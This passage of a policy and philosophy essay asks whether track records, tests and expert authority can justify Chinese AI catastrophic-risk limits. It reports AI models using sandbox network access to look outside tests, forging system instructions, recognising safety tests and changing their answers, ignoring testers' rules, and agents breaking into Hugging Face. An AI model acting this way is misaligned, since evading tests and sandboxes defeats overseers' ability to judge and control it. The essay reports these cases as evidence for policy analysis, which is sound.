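Promotion incentives then made the policy harder to correct. From the early 1990s, a local official who missed the birth targets could lose all chance of promotion, whatever else they had achieved. Many officials and parents responded by hiding births. The 2000 census put fertility at 1.22 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Family planning officials answered that the census had missed many children and continued to use an estimate of about 1.8. They were right about the hidden births, but even 1.8 was too low to justify a one-child rule.

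Evidence from a gentler policy was also available. In 1985 Liang got permission to try his two-child proposal in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi. The county's population grew by about 21 percent between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, compared with about 25 percent nationally. One county is a small sample, but the result gave officials a good reason to test the policy elsewhere. In 2004 and again in later years, demographers formally appealed for a change. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and in 2022 China's population began to shrink.

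The correction came about 35 years after the open letter, even though China held regular censuses and had experts who saw the problem. The family planning bureaucracy, which employed hundreds of thousands of people, had an interest in keeping the policy. To end it, leaders would also have had to admit that much of the suffering had been unnecessary. This is a serious counterexample to Yang and Zhao's claim that the Chinese state is quick to abandon policies with bad side effects because it depends on performance.

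### When reported results were true

Results were easiest to trust when outsiders could see failure, as with an airliner crash, or could compare an official figure with a separate measurement. Officials falsified figures most often when they controlled them and were rewarded for staying on one side of a line, because a small lie could then bring a large reward. Crediting cities for every reduction in pollution would have given them less reason to change a pollution reading of 101 to 100, though they could still have exaggerated the overall improvement.

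Several methods improved reporting. Automatic monitors kept local staff from editing readings, satellites provided a comparison that cities could not influence, and death registration provided a second count of road deaths. None of these methods was perfect, and cities found ways around both automation and outsourcing, so the central government had to keep changing how it checked them.

The central government often wanted to catch local officials who lied, because it needed accurate information to control them. It had less reason to expose its own mistakes. Beijing automated the pollution monitors and prosecuted officials in Linfen, but it left the MU5735 crash investigation unpublished and defended the one-child policy for decades. Independent information about the crash came from an American agency, which had access only because an American company had built the plane. A Chinese AI regulator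 might therefore be good at catching companies that falsify safety tests but much less willing to admit that it had set a safety limit wrongly.

The test for bunching could help such a regulator. Suppose many companies reported scores of 90 or 91 percent on TC260's chatbot test, which has a pass mark of 90, and almost none reported 88 or 89. That would look suspicious, but companies that legitimately improved their models until they passed would produce the same pattern. The regulator would have to repeat the tests with questions the companies had never seen.

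### How closely these hazards resemble AI

None of these studies was about AI, so the comparisons here extend their findings. Nuclear power is the closest match in the size and rarity of the feared disaster, and population policy is the closest in its dependence on experts' models.

| Hazard | Main similarity to catastrophic AI risk | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Complex technology with a few powerful manufacturers | Many flights and near-misses reveal problems early, and a crash is hard to hide |
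| Nuclear power | A very rare accident could cause enormous harm | Engineers understand the main ways a reactor fails and can inspect a fixed site |
| Workplace deaths | Companies may save money by neglecting safety | Accidents are frequent, and each one usually harms people nearby |
| Air quality | Regulators rely on measurements that the measured party can influence | Pollution is physical, and satellites can observe it without permission |
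| Population | Experts use models to justify a limit that others cannot easily check | Growth is slow, and a census can eventually reveal mistakes |

Aviation has the strongest record of success but is a weak guide to catastrophic AI risk, because its regulators had decades of accidents and near-misses to learn from. AI companies could also collect reports of smaller failures, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop. But the link between those failures and a catastrophe is much less certain than the link between unstable landings and crashes.

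The problem of false measurements applies more directly to AI. Regulators depend on developers for access to a model, and a company that wants permission to release it has the same motive to falsify results as a mayor who wants one more blue-sky day. Unlike the other hazards, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as in the cases TC260 cites in Framework 3.0, so even an honest monitor might not be enough.

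## Can past results show that a catastrophic-risk limit is sound?

A clean record cannot show that a limit on catastrophic risk is sound within any period a government could wait for. Twenty years could pass without a catastrophe even under a very dangerous limit, and China published its first AI safety framework only in September 2024. The case for Chinese risk lines therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as test results and reports of smaller failures. Outsiders can see only part of that evidence, and it can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

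### Why a prevented catastrophe leaves no trace

Officials who set economic policy get new growth figures every few months. If output falls, they can change the policy and check the next figures. They can monitor air quality in much the same way, and even where cities falsified their readings, satellites eventually provided a check. This feedback allows the quick corrections that Yang and Zhao credit for China's growth.

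A limit on catastrophic AI risk provides almost no feedback of this kind. If ten years pass without a disaster, the limit may have prevented one, it may have been unnecessary because no model could have caused one, or it may have been far too loose and everyone was lucky. The ten years look the same in all these cases. Demographers could at least check the claims made for the one-child policy by comparing China with countries that had no such policy. A similar comparison is much harder for AI, because models cross borders and a catastrophe might too.

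### How much a clean record can show

Let *r* be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year under a given limit. If *r* stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the probability of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out only those values of *r* that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. For twenty years, the highest value that survives is

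*r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14*,

or about 14 percent a year. A country running that enormous risk would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through two decades unharmed.

Statisticians approximate this calculation by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. To show that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year, a regulator would need 3/0.001, or about 3,000 clean years. The problem is much easier when trials are plentiful, as in aviation. Chinese airlines flew roughly 50 million hours from 2016 to 2020 without a major accident. By the same approximation, their accident rate is below 3/50, or 0.06 per million hours, well within the official goal of 0.15.

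A confidence limit doesn't tell us how likely it is that the regulator is any good. For that we need Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a sound regulator allows a risk of 0.1 percent a year and an unsound one allows 2 percent, and we start by thinking that either is equally likely. A sound regulator has a 99.0 percent chance of ten clean years (0.999¹⁰), and an unsound one has an 81.7 percent chance (0.98¹⁰). The probability that the regulator is sound, given ten clean years, is therefore

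*0.990 / (0.990 + 0.817) ≈ 0.55*.

A decade without a catastrophe has moved us from 50 percent to 55 percent. The table extends both calculations.

| Clean years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out at 95% confidence | Probability that the regulator is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 51% |
| 10 | 26% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 59% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

China is close to the first row, though even that overstates its position, because it has had no binding limit on dangerous capabilities in the two years since September 2024.

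A catastrophe would be much more informative than a safe record. A single year with one catastrophe would cut the probability that the regulator was sound from 50 percent to about 5 percent, but people would learn this only after the harm.

The example assumes only two kinds of regulator, and the result depends on how reckless the unsound kind is. If the unsound kind allowed a risk of 20 percent a year, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that a regulator is sound to about 90 percent. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence against gross incompetence. The calculation also assumes that people would recognise a catastrophe if it happened, which is less certain for a gradual loss of control than for an epidemic.

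The least realistic assumption is that the risk stays constant. If it starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every year as models improve, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 90 percent, but the risk in the eleventh year is about 10 percent. A good record with weaker models is therefore weak evidence of whether a limit on stronger ones is sound.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Some catastrophes would kill everyone who could record them. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far.

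Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how large the resulting error could be. Their example can be restated with 1,000 imaginary planets. Each has a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and an eruption wipes out the inhabitants nine times in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption. People survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 50, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 percent, or 5.5 times as high. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

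The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors' records contain too few disasters, but argues that survival is itself evidence that the danger was low, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet have survived ten periods, with one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 percent or 10 percent. Among planets whose inhabitants survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 50 percent. But inhabitants are about 150 times as likely to survive all ten periods if the chance is 10 percent. Together, these facts favour 10 percent by about 40 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin ten times and saw one head would get the same odds when comparing a 10 percent chance of heads with a 50 percent chance.

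Thomas seems to have the better argument, because what we should believe depends on all our evidence, including the fact that we are here. But the dispute matters little for AI risk lines. Most of the catastrophes they are meant to prevent would leave plenty of witnesses. For the rest, ten clean years raise the regulator's probability that the line is sound from 50 to 55 percent on Thomas's view and leave it at 50 percent on the opposing view.

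Ćirković and colleagues also suggest a way around the problem. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt the solar system from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on Earth's history.

### Evidence that could replace a track record

A defender of Chinese risk lines can make a similar argument. People judge nuclear regulators without waiting for a reactor to melt down, and they can judge an AI regulator by near misses, capability tests, incident reports, outside audits and its competence in related fields. This is the best reply to the statistics. Its strength depends on whether the evidence is relevant to catastrophic AI risk, whether the people supplying it have reason to distort it, and whether those asked to accept the limit can check it.

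Competence in other fields affects the starting point of the Bayesian calculation. Someone impressed by China's record in aviation and nuclear power might begin 80 percent confident that its AI regulator is sound. Ten clean years would then raise that only to 83 percent, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the other fields. Outsiders can check much of that record, but its relevance is more doubtful. Agencies other than the CAC and TC260 made flying and nuclear power safer, and their knowledge of engines and reactors does not carry over to machine learning. A willingness to delay a valuable industry could carry over, and the CAC has shown some. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But those rules were mainly about content, where the state has political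 reasons to be strict.

Near misses are more relevant, because they involve the same technology. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews what Chinese laboratories disclosed in their 2026 technical papers. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents that used the network access in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek reported that its model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. No laboratory reported that a model had broken through a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside organisation's systems.

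A regulator can estimate catastrophic risk from near misses only if it also knows how often a near miss would escalate. If there are 50 serious control failures a year and one in 10,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.5 percent. If one in 1,000 would, it is about 5 percent. Companies can count the failures, but nobody has the data to choose between those two rates. Near misses are more useful for finding faults to repair than for showing that the remaining risk is small.

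The laboratories also decide what goes into their papers. Colville found that MiniMax wrote openly about some kinds of cheating by its models but did not say whether they had tried to leave a sandbox. So a fall in published near misses could mean that models had become safer or that companies were reporting less.

Compulsory incident reports should be harder to suppress. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's binding rules on incident reporting. Under the 2025 measures that Colville describes, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to tell the public. The CAC may therefore have evidence that justifies confidence but be unable to share it, or have alarming evidence and choose to withhold it. The United States also has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure.

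Victims can sometimes tell the public about an incident before the developer does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026, the public heard about it from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its account. Colville doubts that this would work as well in China, where a victim would also report to the authorities. Z.ai, for example, removed a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

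### Outside tests of Chinese models

Evidence from testing Chinese models is unusually easy to get because many Chinese developers release their models with open weights. Foreign researchers can test these models without asking the company or the Chinese government for permission.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

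The two institutes call these results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the way Moonshot hosted the model before releasing its weights limited which tests the institutes could run. The samples were also small, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. If the 41 tasks were a random sample, K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7 percent under the rare-event formula, which would be more than enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

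K3's reported escape from a UK AISI sandbox in August is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* attributes the claim to Frontier Security, an American security company, not the institute. Colville adds that the sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach some websites. The episode suggests that K3 will look outside a test for answers, but it does not show that it can get through a secure barrier.

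CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in its comparison. GLM-5.2 resisted some attempts to get around its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. Its successor, GLM-5.3, completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

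Foreign testers have their own interests. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and Anthropic, which also tested GLM-5.3, is a competitor. Open weights reduce this problem because anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test.

China also has a testing programme, run by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), in the newsletter ChinAI, the benchmark is the best of three Chinese efforts for regular updates. CAICT is better placed than foreigners to get companies to cooperate, but it belongs to the state whose judgement the tests would have to vindicate.

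These tests all measure models, so they provide only indirect evidence about the regulator. The K3 results show that no Chinese rule kept a model with weak cyber safeguards off the market, but they don't show why.

### How well tests predict catastrophe

Researchers on both sides of the Pacific agree that current tests are a poor basis for declaring a model safe. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including some from Alibaba, Huawei, CAICT, OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It describes models' ability to undermine human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and its research priorities include tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested and might hide what it can do.

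Such hiding can make a test much less reliable. If one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, and safe models always pass, then a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and that chance rises to almost 6 percent. This scenario is simplified, but The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models that recognised safety tests and changed their answers.

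A test can also measure the wrong thing. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. A test that recorded only whether the answer was correct would have missed this. For biological weapons, the Singapore contributors want practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and studies of how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A high score on a biology exam does not show how much a model adds, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

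Tests also go out of date quickly. In December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that two OpenAI models had also carried out original security research on their own, something testers had not seen before. A regulator that ties its limit to a particular test may find within months that the test no longer separates the most dangerous models from the rest.

Outside audits could correct some of these weaknesses, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the external reviews companies already commission are not truly independent. The reviewers also found that companies do too little to check whether test results hold in the real world. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

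An audit could also test the regulator directly. Independent researchers could prepare models with known dangerous abilities, mix them with harmless ones and submit them all for approval. If the regulator caught all of 60 dangerous models, the same shortcut would put its miss rate below 3/60, or 5 percent. The regulator would have a track record within months, but only for the kinds of danger the researchers had thought of.

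### Limits that are too strict

A clean record is equally poor evidence of whether a limit is too cautious. A regulator that banned every advanced model would also have no catastrophes to report. Over ten years, a regulator that allowed no risk would be certain of a clean record, and one that allowed a 0.1 percent risk each year would have a 99 percent chance of one, so the two would be hard to distinguish by their records.

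The losses from caution are partly visible. Companies know how long a launch was delayed, as they did in 2023, and Z.ai knows it held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing. But nobody can identify the patients a delayed medical system would have saved, or the companies that founders never started.

Strict limits can also make people less safe. The Standard reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse what the agents had done because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A limit that kept such a model from attackers would also have denied it to Hugging Face. The Singapore contributors, however, argue that uncertainty about safety is holding back the adoption of AI, so a limit that people trusted might speed it up.

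Weighing a limit's harms against its benefits requires knowing how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which a clean record cannot show. Suppose a limit delays a medical system by a year, and the delay causes 5,000 deaths. Suppose it also reduces the chance of an accident that would kill ten million people. If it lowers that chance by 0.05 percentage points, it prevents 5,000 deaths on average and breaks even. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it prevents 1,000 deaths on average, a fifth of the number it causes. No regulator can currently distinguish between those two reductions. One that could would still have to decide whether a small chance of an enormous disaster should count for more than the average number of deaths implies.

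## Can better results give experts a right to decide for others?

Better results give people a good reason to take experts' advice, and in an emergency they can justify a temporary binding order. But they do not by themselves give experts a standing right to decide how much catastrophic risk everyone else must live with. An AI regulator would have less authority than states usually claim even under Joseph Raz's theory, in which authority depends heavily on who judges better.

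The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to do something. A doctor making a diagnosis has theoretical authority. If TC260's experts had only theoretical authority, companies should believe their warnings but could still decide for themselves how to act.

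Practical authority also comes in different strengths. A state with a liberty to rule does nothing wrong when it issues and enforces an order, even if nobody has a duty to obey. A state with the power to impose duties can make it wrong to disobey. A state with a full right to rule has both, and its subjects owe it obedience. If the CAC has only a liberty to rule, it may order a company not to release a dangerous model and enforce that order, but the company does nothing wrong merely by ignoring it.

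### Raz's test for authority

Raz, a legal philosopher, set out his theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revisited it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He calls it the service conception, because he thinks authorities exist to serve the people they bind. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, counts at least three conditions in it:

1. Dependence. Directives should reflect reasons that already apply to the people they bind. A developer already has a moral reason not to release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. An order against the release should rest on that reason, and not on a ministry's wish to help a rival company.
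2. Normal justification. People must be likely to act better on those reasons by following the directives than by relying on their own judgement.
3. Independence. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom anyone marries.

Raz adds that a legitimate directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons and is not just weighed alongside them. Suppose a regulator is right about 90 percent of models and a company is right about 70 percent. A company that obeys only when it agrees is following its own judgement every time, so it is still right only 70 percent of the time. To benefit from the regulator's skill, it has to obey even when it disagrees. Raz leaves room for an exception when a mistake is obvious without redoing the whole analysis, such as an order that names the wrong model.

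An authority can also pass Raz's test without knowing more than its subjects. Several developers may each be willing to pause if their rivals do too. A regulator that sets one pause date for all of them helps them act on a reason they share. Coordination of this kind is probably the most secure basis for a binding AI limit, because it doesn't depend on a track record that nobody can have yet.

Some philosophers base political authority mainly on tasks they consider urgent enough to justify a state's rule without anyone's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them functionalists. A. John Simmons objects that people may serve an urgent end in their own way. Nobody has to pay dues to Amnesty International merely because it protects human rights well. A developer might similarly offer to fund safety research instead of obeying a limit. But the funding would not help much if the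 developer's model caused the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent, whereas a person who gives to another charity does not damage Amnesty's work.

Functionalists also struggle to explain why one person should obey when a single act of disobedience changes nothing. This difficulty is smaller for advanced AI, because few companies build the most capable models and one release could be enough to cause the harm. Still, the need for coordination is much more a reason to have a common line than a reason to choose any particular one, because a limit that was far too loose would coordinate developers just as well.

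### A regulator with partial authority

On Raz's test, a regulator can have authority over some decisions and not others. Suppose it reviews commercial models and models from state projects that senior leaders have praised in public. Commercial developers hope to earn money from their models, so they would release more of the dangerous ones than the regulator would. But officials hesitate to stop the state models.

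| Models | Who decides | Dangerous models released (of 10) | Safe models blocked (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Developers | 4 | 2 |
| Commercial | Regulator | 1 | 9 |
| Favoured state projects | Developers | 4 | 2 |
| Favoured state projects | Regulator | 7 | 1 |

Let the release of a dangerous model be *w* times as bad as the blocking of a safe one. For commercial models, the regulator does less harm than the developers if

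*w + 9 < 4w + 2*, or *w > 7/3*.

Nearly everyone would agree that releasing a model capable of causing a catastrophe is more than two and a third times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The regulator therefore passes the test of normal justification for commercial models. For the state projects, it does less harm only if

*7w + 1 < 4w + 2*, or *w < 1/3*.

Hardly anyone would think blocking a safe model is three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, so the regulator fails in this case. If it ordered a state laboratory to release a model that the laboratory's engineers considered dangerous, the engineers would have no duty to obey. Such favouritism is realistic, since Fisman and Wang found that politically connected Chinese companies had higher worker death rates.

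The example also shows that people must make a moral judgement before they can say who performs better. Someone who thought *w* was 2 would conclude from the same error rates that the commercial developers did better.

A regulator's authority may also differ between companies. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that understands its models better than the CAC might not have to defer to it. This is a problem for a regulator because the laboratories that know the most also tend to build the most dangerous systems. The regulator could reply that profit distorts a company's judgement of its own product, even if its staff are experts. It could also appeal to the need for coordination, which applies to experts and beginners alike.

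States rarely claim such limited authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks a state claims that its laws displace every competing reason unless the law itself makes an exception. A body that was good at testing models for biological risks would earn, at most, authority over those risks. It would not gain the right to decide which political opinions a chatbot may express, although TC260 writes rules on both.

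An authority's legitimacy may also depend on what its subjects can know. On Raz's account, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and Kirby asks whether Raz's theory needs reliable belief as a fourth condition at all. If it does, a Chinese regulator could be excellent and still lack authority over companies that cannot find out how good it is. Large companies that help draft TC260's texts can judge this better than a small developer or an ordinary citizen can, but even they cannot learn from a few years without incident whether a limit on catastrophic risk is sound.

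Other critics deny that authority follows from better compliance. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, tests several readings of the normal justification condition and concludes that it fails on each. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that the condition does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Many people think, for example, that a parliament can bind a citizen who understands a subject better than its members do, because she had a fair say in choosing them. If they are right, Raz's test leaves out a source of authority that elected governments have, and a state without elections cannot make up for lacking it by performing well.

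### Instrumentalism, merit and service

The American philosopher Richard Arneson relies even more heavily on results. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. A vote is a small amount of power over other people's lives, and he thinks power over others always needs a justification. He argues that a form of government is justified by protecting people's rights and interests better than the available alternatives would. This view is called instrumentalism, because it treats political institutions as instruments for producing just outcomes.

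An instrumentalist would not object to a Chinese risk line merely because nobody voted for it. But Arneson judges political arrangements by all their effects over time. If the institutions that set a good AI limit also silenced the scientists who might find its faults, he would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of the limit. On this view, a defender of Chinese risk lines would need to show that the institutions behind them produce better results overall, and much of the evidence for that is missing. Arneson thinks democracy may well do best in modern conditions.

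Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has spent much of his career in China, offers a defence closer to Chinese practice. *The China Model* (2015) defends political meritocracy, the selection of leaders for superior ability and virtue. Bell favours local elections, policy experiments at middle levels of government, and top leaders who have proved themselves through examinations and long service. He worries that voters neglect people who are affected by their decisions but cannot vote, such as future generations. This concern applies to catastrophic AI risk, since voters might accept a danger that will mostly fall on people not yet born.

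Bell wants leaders with good moral judgement as well as skill, so his argument extends to the choice of how much risk to tolerate, which a simple appeal to technical knowledge does not. The argument depends on whether the party promotes such people. Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders with stronger economic growth were more likely to win promotion. But Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) found no evidence that growth raised officials' rank in the party's Central Committee. Education, tax collection and connections to senior leaders mattered more. Neither study measured virtue, and we can learn little from either about how officials would handle a rare disaster. Bell acknowledges that a meritocracy may lack legitimacy with its own people and suggests that a referendum, which China has not held, could help.

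The Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan gives a Confucian account of political authority in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014). Early Confucian thinkers held that rulers exist for the good of the people. In the *Mencius*, a collection of a fourth-century BCE thinker's sayings, the people matter most and the ruler least. Chan concludes that nobody, whether king or voter, owns political authority or has a natural right to it. Like Raz, he justifies authority by the service it provides.

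Chan also requires that rulers care for the people and that the people willingly accept their rule. Good results alone cannot satisfy this condition, nor can obedience that comes from fear. The list experiments on political trust suggest that some of the support people express is not sincere, so they matter more to Chan's argument than to Arneson's.

Chan uses Confucianism to defend a partly elected legislature rather than one-party rule. He proposes an elected chamber and a second chamber of experienced public servants, chosen for their ability and character by people who have worked with them. Adapted to AI, his proposal would let respected experts review a risk line, but elected representatives would share the decision. The Confucian case for competent rulers is thus compatible with elections, which Chan thinks can help keep rulers committed to the people's good.

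### Does being right make someone the boss?

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know those answers better than others. But he argues that it is a mistake, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, to infer that those people therefore have authority over others. A dietician may know exactly what a stranger should eat, but the stranger can ignore her if she orders him to put down a cake, because she needs more than knowledge to have authority over him.

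Estlund thinks political power over people must be justifiable in terms acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A group that is better informed on average may also share biases that nobody has yet identified. A reasonable citizen could accept that the engineers who helped draft TC260's frameworks know the most about AI but still suspect that they care too much about the industry's growth, and more proof of their technical skill would give her no reason to drop that suspicion.

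Defenders of expert authority can point out that a risk line protects other people, whereas a dietician who tells a man not to eat cake interferes in a choice that mainly affects him. A bystander does not need to be elected to grab the wheel from a driver who is about to hit a child. If a developer is about to release a model that will clearly cause mass death, a state may likewise stop it. The state is then at liberty to enforce the limit, whether or not its experts have authority over anyone.

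This reply succeeds in clear cases, but governments write risk lines mostly for unclear ones. If competent people disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the regulator cannot justify its order by the danger alone. It also needs the authority to settle the disagreement, which Estlund says knowledge does not confer. Arneson would answer that some reasonable people also reject majority rule, so a demand for terms acceptable to everyone might make every government illegitimate. That is a real problem for Estlund's standard of justification, but it does not show that knowledge confers authority. Even if Estlund's standard is too demanding, the dietician still cannot give orders.

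Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related argument about AI itself, mostly with private companies in mind. He notes that social media platforms gave many more people a way to speak and organise, but the public did not treat this as authorisation and increasingly asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises write important AI rules and give reasons ordinary people can follow, and that people be able to challenge the result. He uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, so his evidence shows that people may reject a power that delivers results, while Estlund's argument is about whether they would be right to reject it.

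### Equal standing

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano objects on grounds of equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a society must advance its members' interests equally, in a way they can see. People are fallible and disagree about what equal treatment requires. They also tend to understand their own interests better than other people's and to favour them without noticing. If one group decides for everyone, the others have no good reason to trust that their interests count equally. An equal vote gives each person a visible way to correct other people's biases, so overriding the result treats some people's judgement as inferior.

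Christiano's argument applies to AI limits even if the experts are sincere. AI companies helped draft the limits, but the people who might die if a limit is too loose had no comparable role, and neither did patients who might gain from a looser one. Public comment on a draft would help, but officials can ignore it in a way that a losing party cannot ignore an election.

One reply is that equal concern does not require equal power. A good hospital treats patients as equals without letting them vote on who receives a kidney first. Bell and Chan could say the same of a state whose officials weigh everyone's interests fairly. The comparison is fair, but doctors usually work under laws that someone else made, and patients can complain to people outside the hospital. Without these checks, patients would have to trust that the doctors were fair. Chinese families who suffered under the one-child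 policy were in roughly that position.

A problem with Christiano's view is that people with equal votes may choose a dangerously loose risk limit. He accepts that democratic authority has limits, mainly when a majority denies some citizens their equal standing, but exposing everyone to the same high risk would not obviously do that. His argument therefore supports citizens' claim to take part in the decision, but does not show that they will decide well.

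### Who should choose how much risk to accept?

Even perfect agreement on the science would not settle where a risk line belongs. Suppose everyone accepts that a new class of models would save 20,000 lives a year through better medicine. Everyone also accepts that it would carry a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 100 million people. The average cost of the accident is

*100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 lives a year*,

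or half the number that the medicine saves.

Someone who counts only average deaths would allow the models. Someone who thinks 100 million deaths at once would be far worse than the same number spread over centuries might refuse. Another person might refuse because the people who die would not be the patients who gain. None of them has made a mistake about machine learning, and an engineer's training does not help to choose between their views.

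Research on nuclear power shows that such disagreements are common. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports that members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed yearly deaths. The lay groups estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they also gave weight to its potential for disaster, people's lack of control over it and the threat to future generations. Lay people can be wrong about facts, but Slovic's findings mean that a regulator cannot assume that everyone who wants a stricter limit has misunderstood the science.

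The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that each person has a claim not to have others expose them to danger. The claim is overridden only if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On his view, a regulator has to ask whether the people in danger share a technology's benefits, as well as whether its total benefits exceed its total risks.

Defenders of expert rule might answer that moral questions have better and worse answers too. If some people are wiser about risk, as Bell would say good leaders are, perhaps they should set the tolerated risk, *T*. But such people are hard to identify, because nobody can test a person's choice of *T* unless people first agree on the right value. China has no such test for members of TC260, whom it needs mainly for their technical knowledge.

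Citizens also have an interest in living under institutions they can recognise as their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Anna Stilz thinks political institutions should in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people subject to them. Her argument seems to support extending Raz's independence condition from individuals to whole societies. Perhaps a society should decide for itself how much danger to accept in return for growth or medicine, even if an outsider would choose better. A company's claim to decide for itself whether to endanger others is much weaker, and is not comparable to a person's claim to choose a spouse.

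Christiano proposes that citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out how to achieve them. For AI, citizens or their representatives would set *T*, and specialists would estimate the risk and find where the line falls. The specialists would still make some value judgements, but they could publish them and show how stricter ones would move the line. Without a published figure for *T*, nobody outside TC260's drafting process can tell what experts have decided on the public's behalf.

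### The emergency argument

A slow democratic debate about risk would be little use if a dangerous model were already spreading. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that protecting people's basic safety can take priority over democracy and individual rights in a crisis. In his account, foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and into the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways people find acceptable. That standard varies with time and place, and in many countries today it includes elections and rights.

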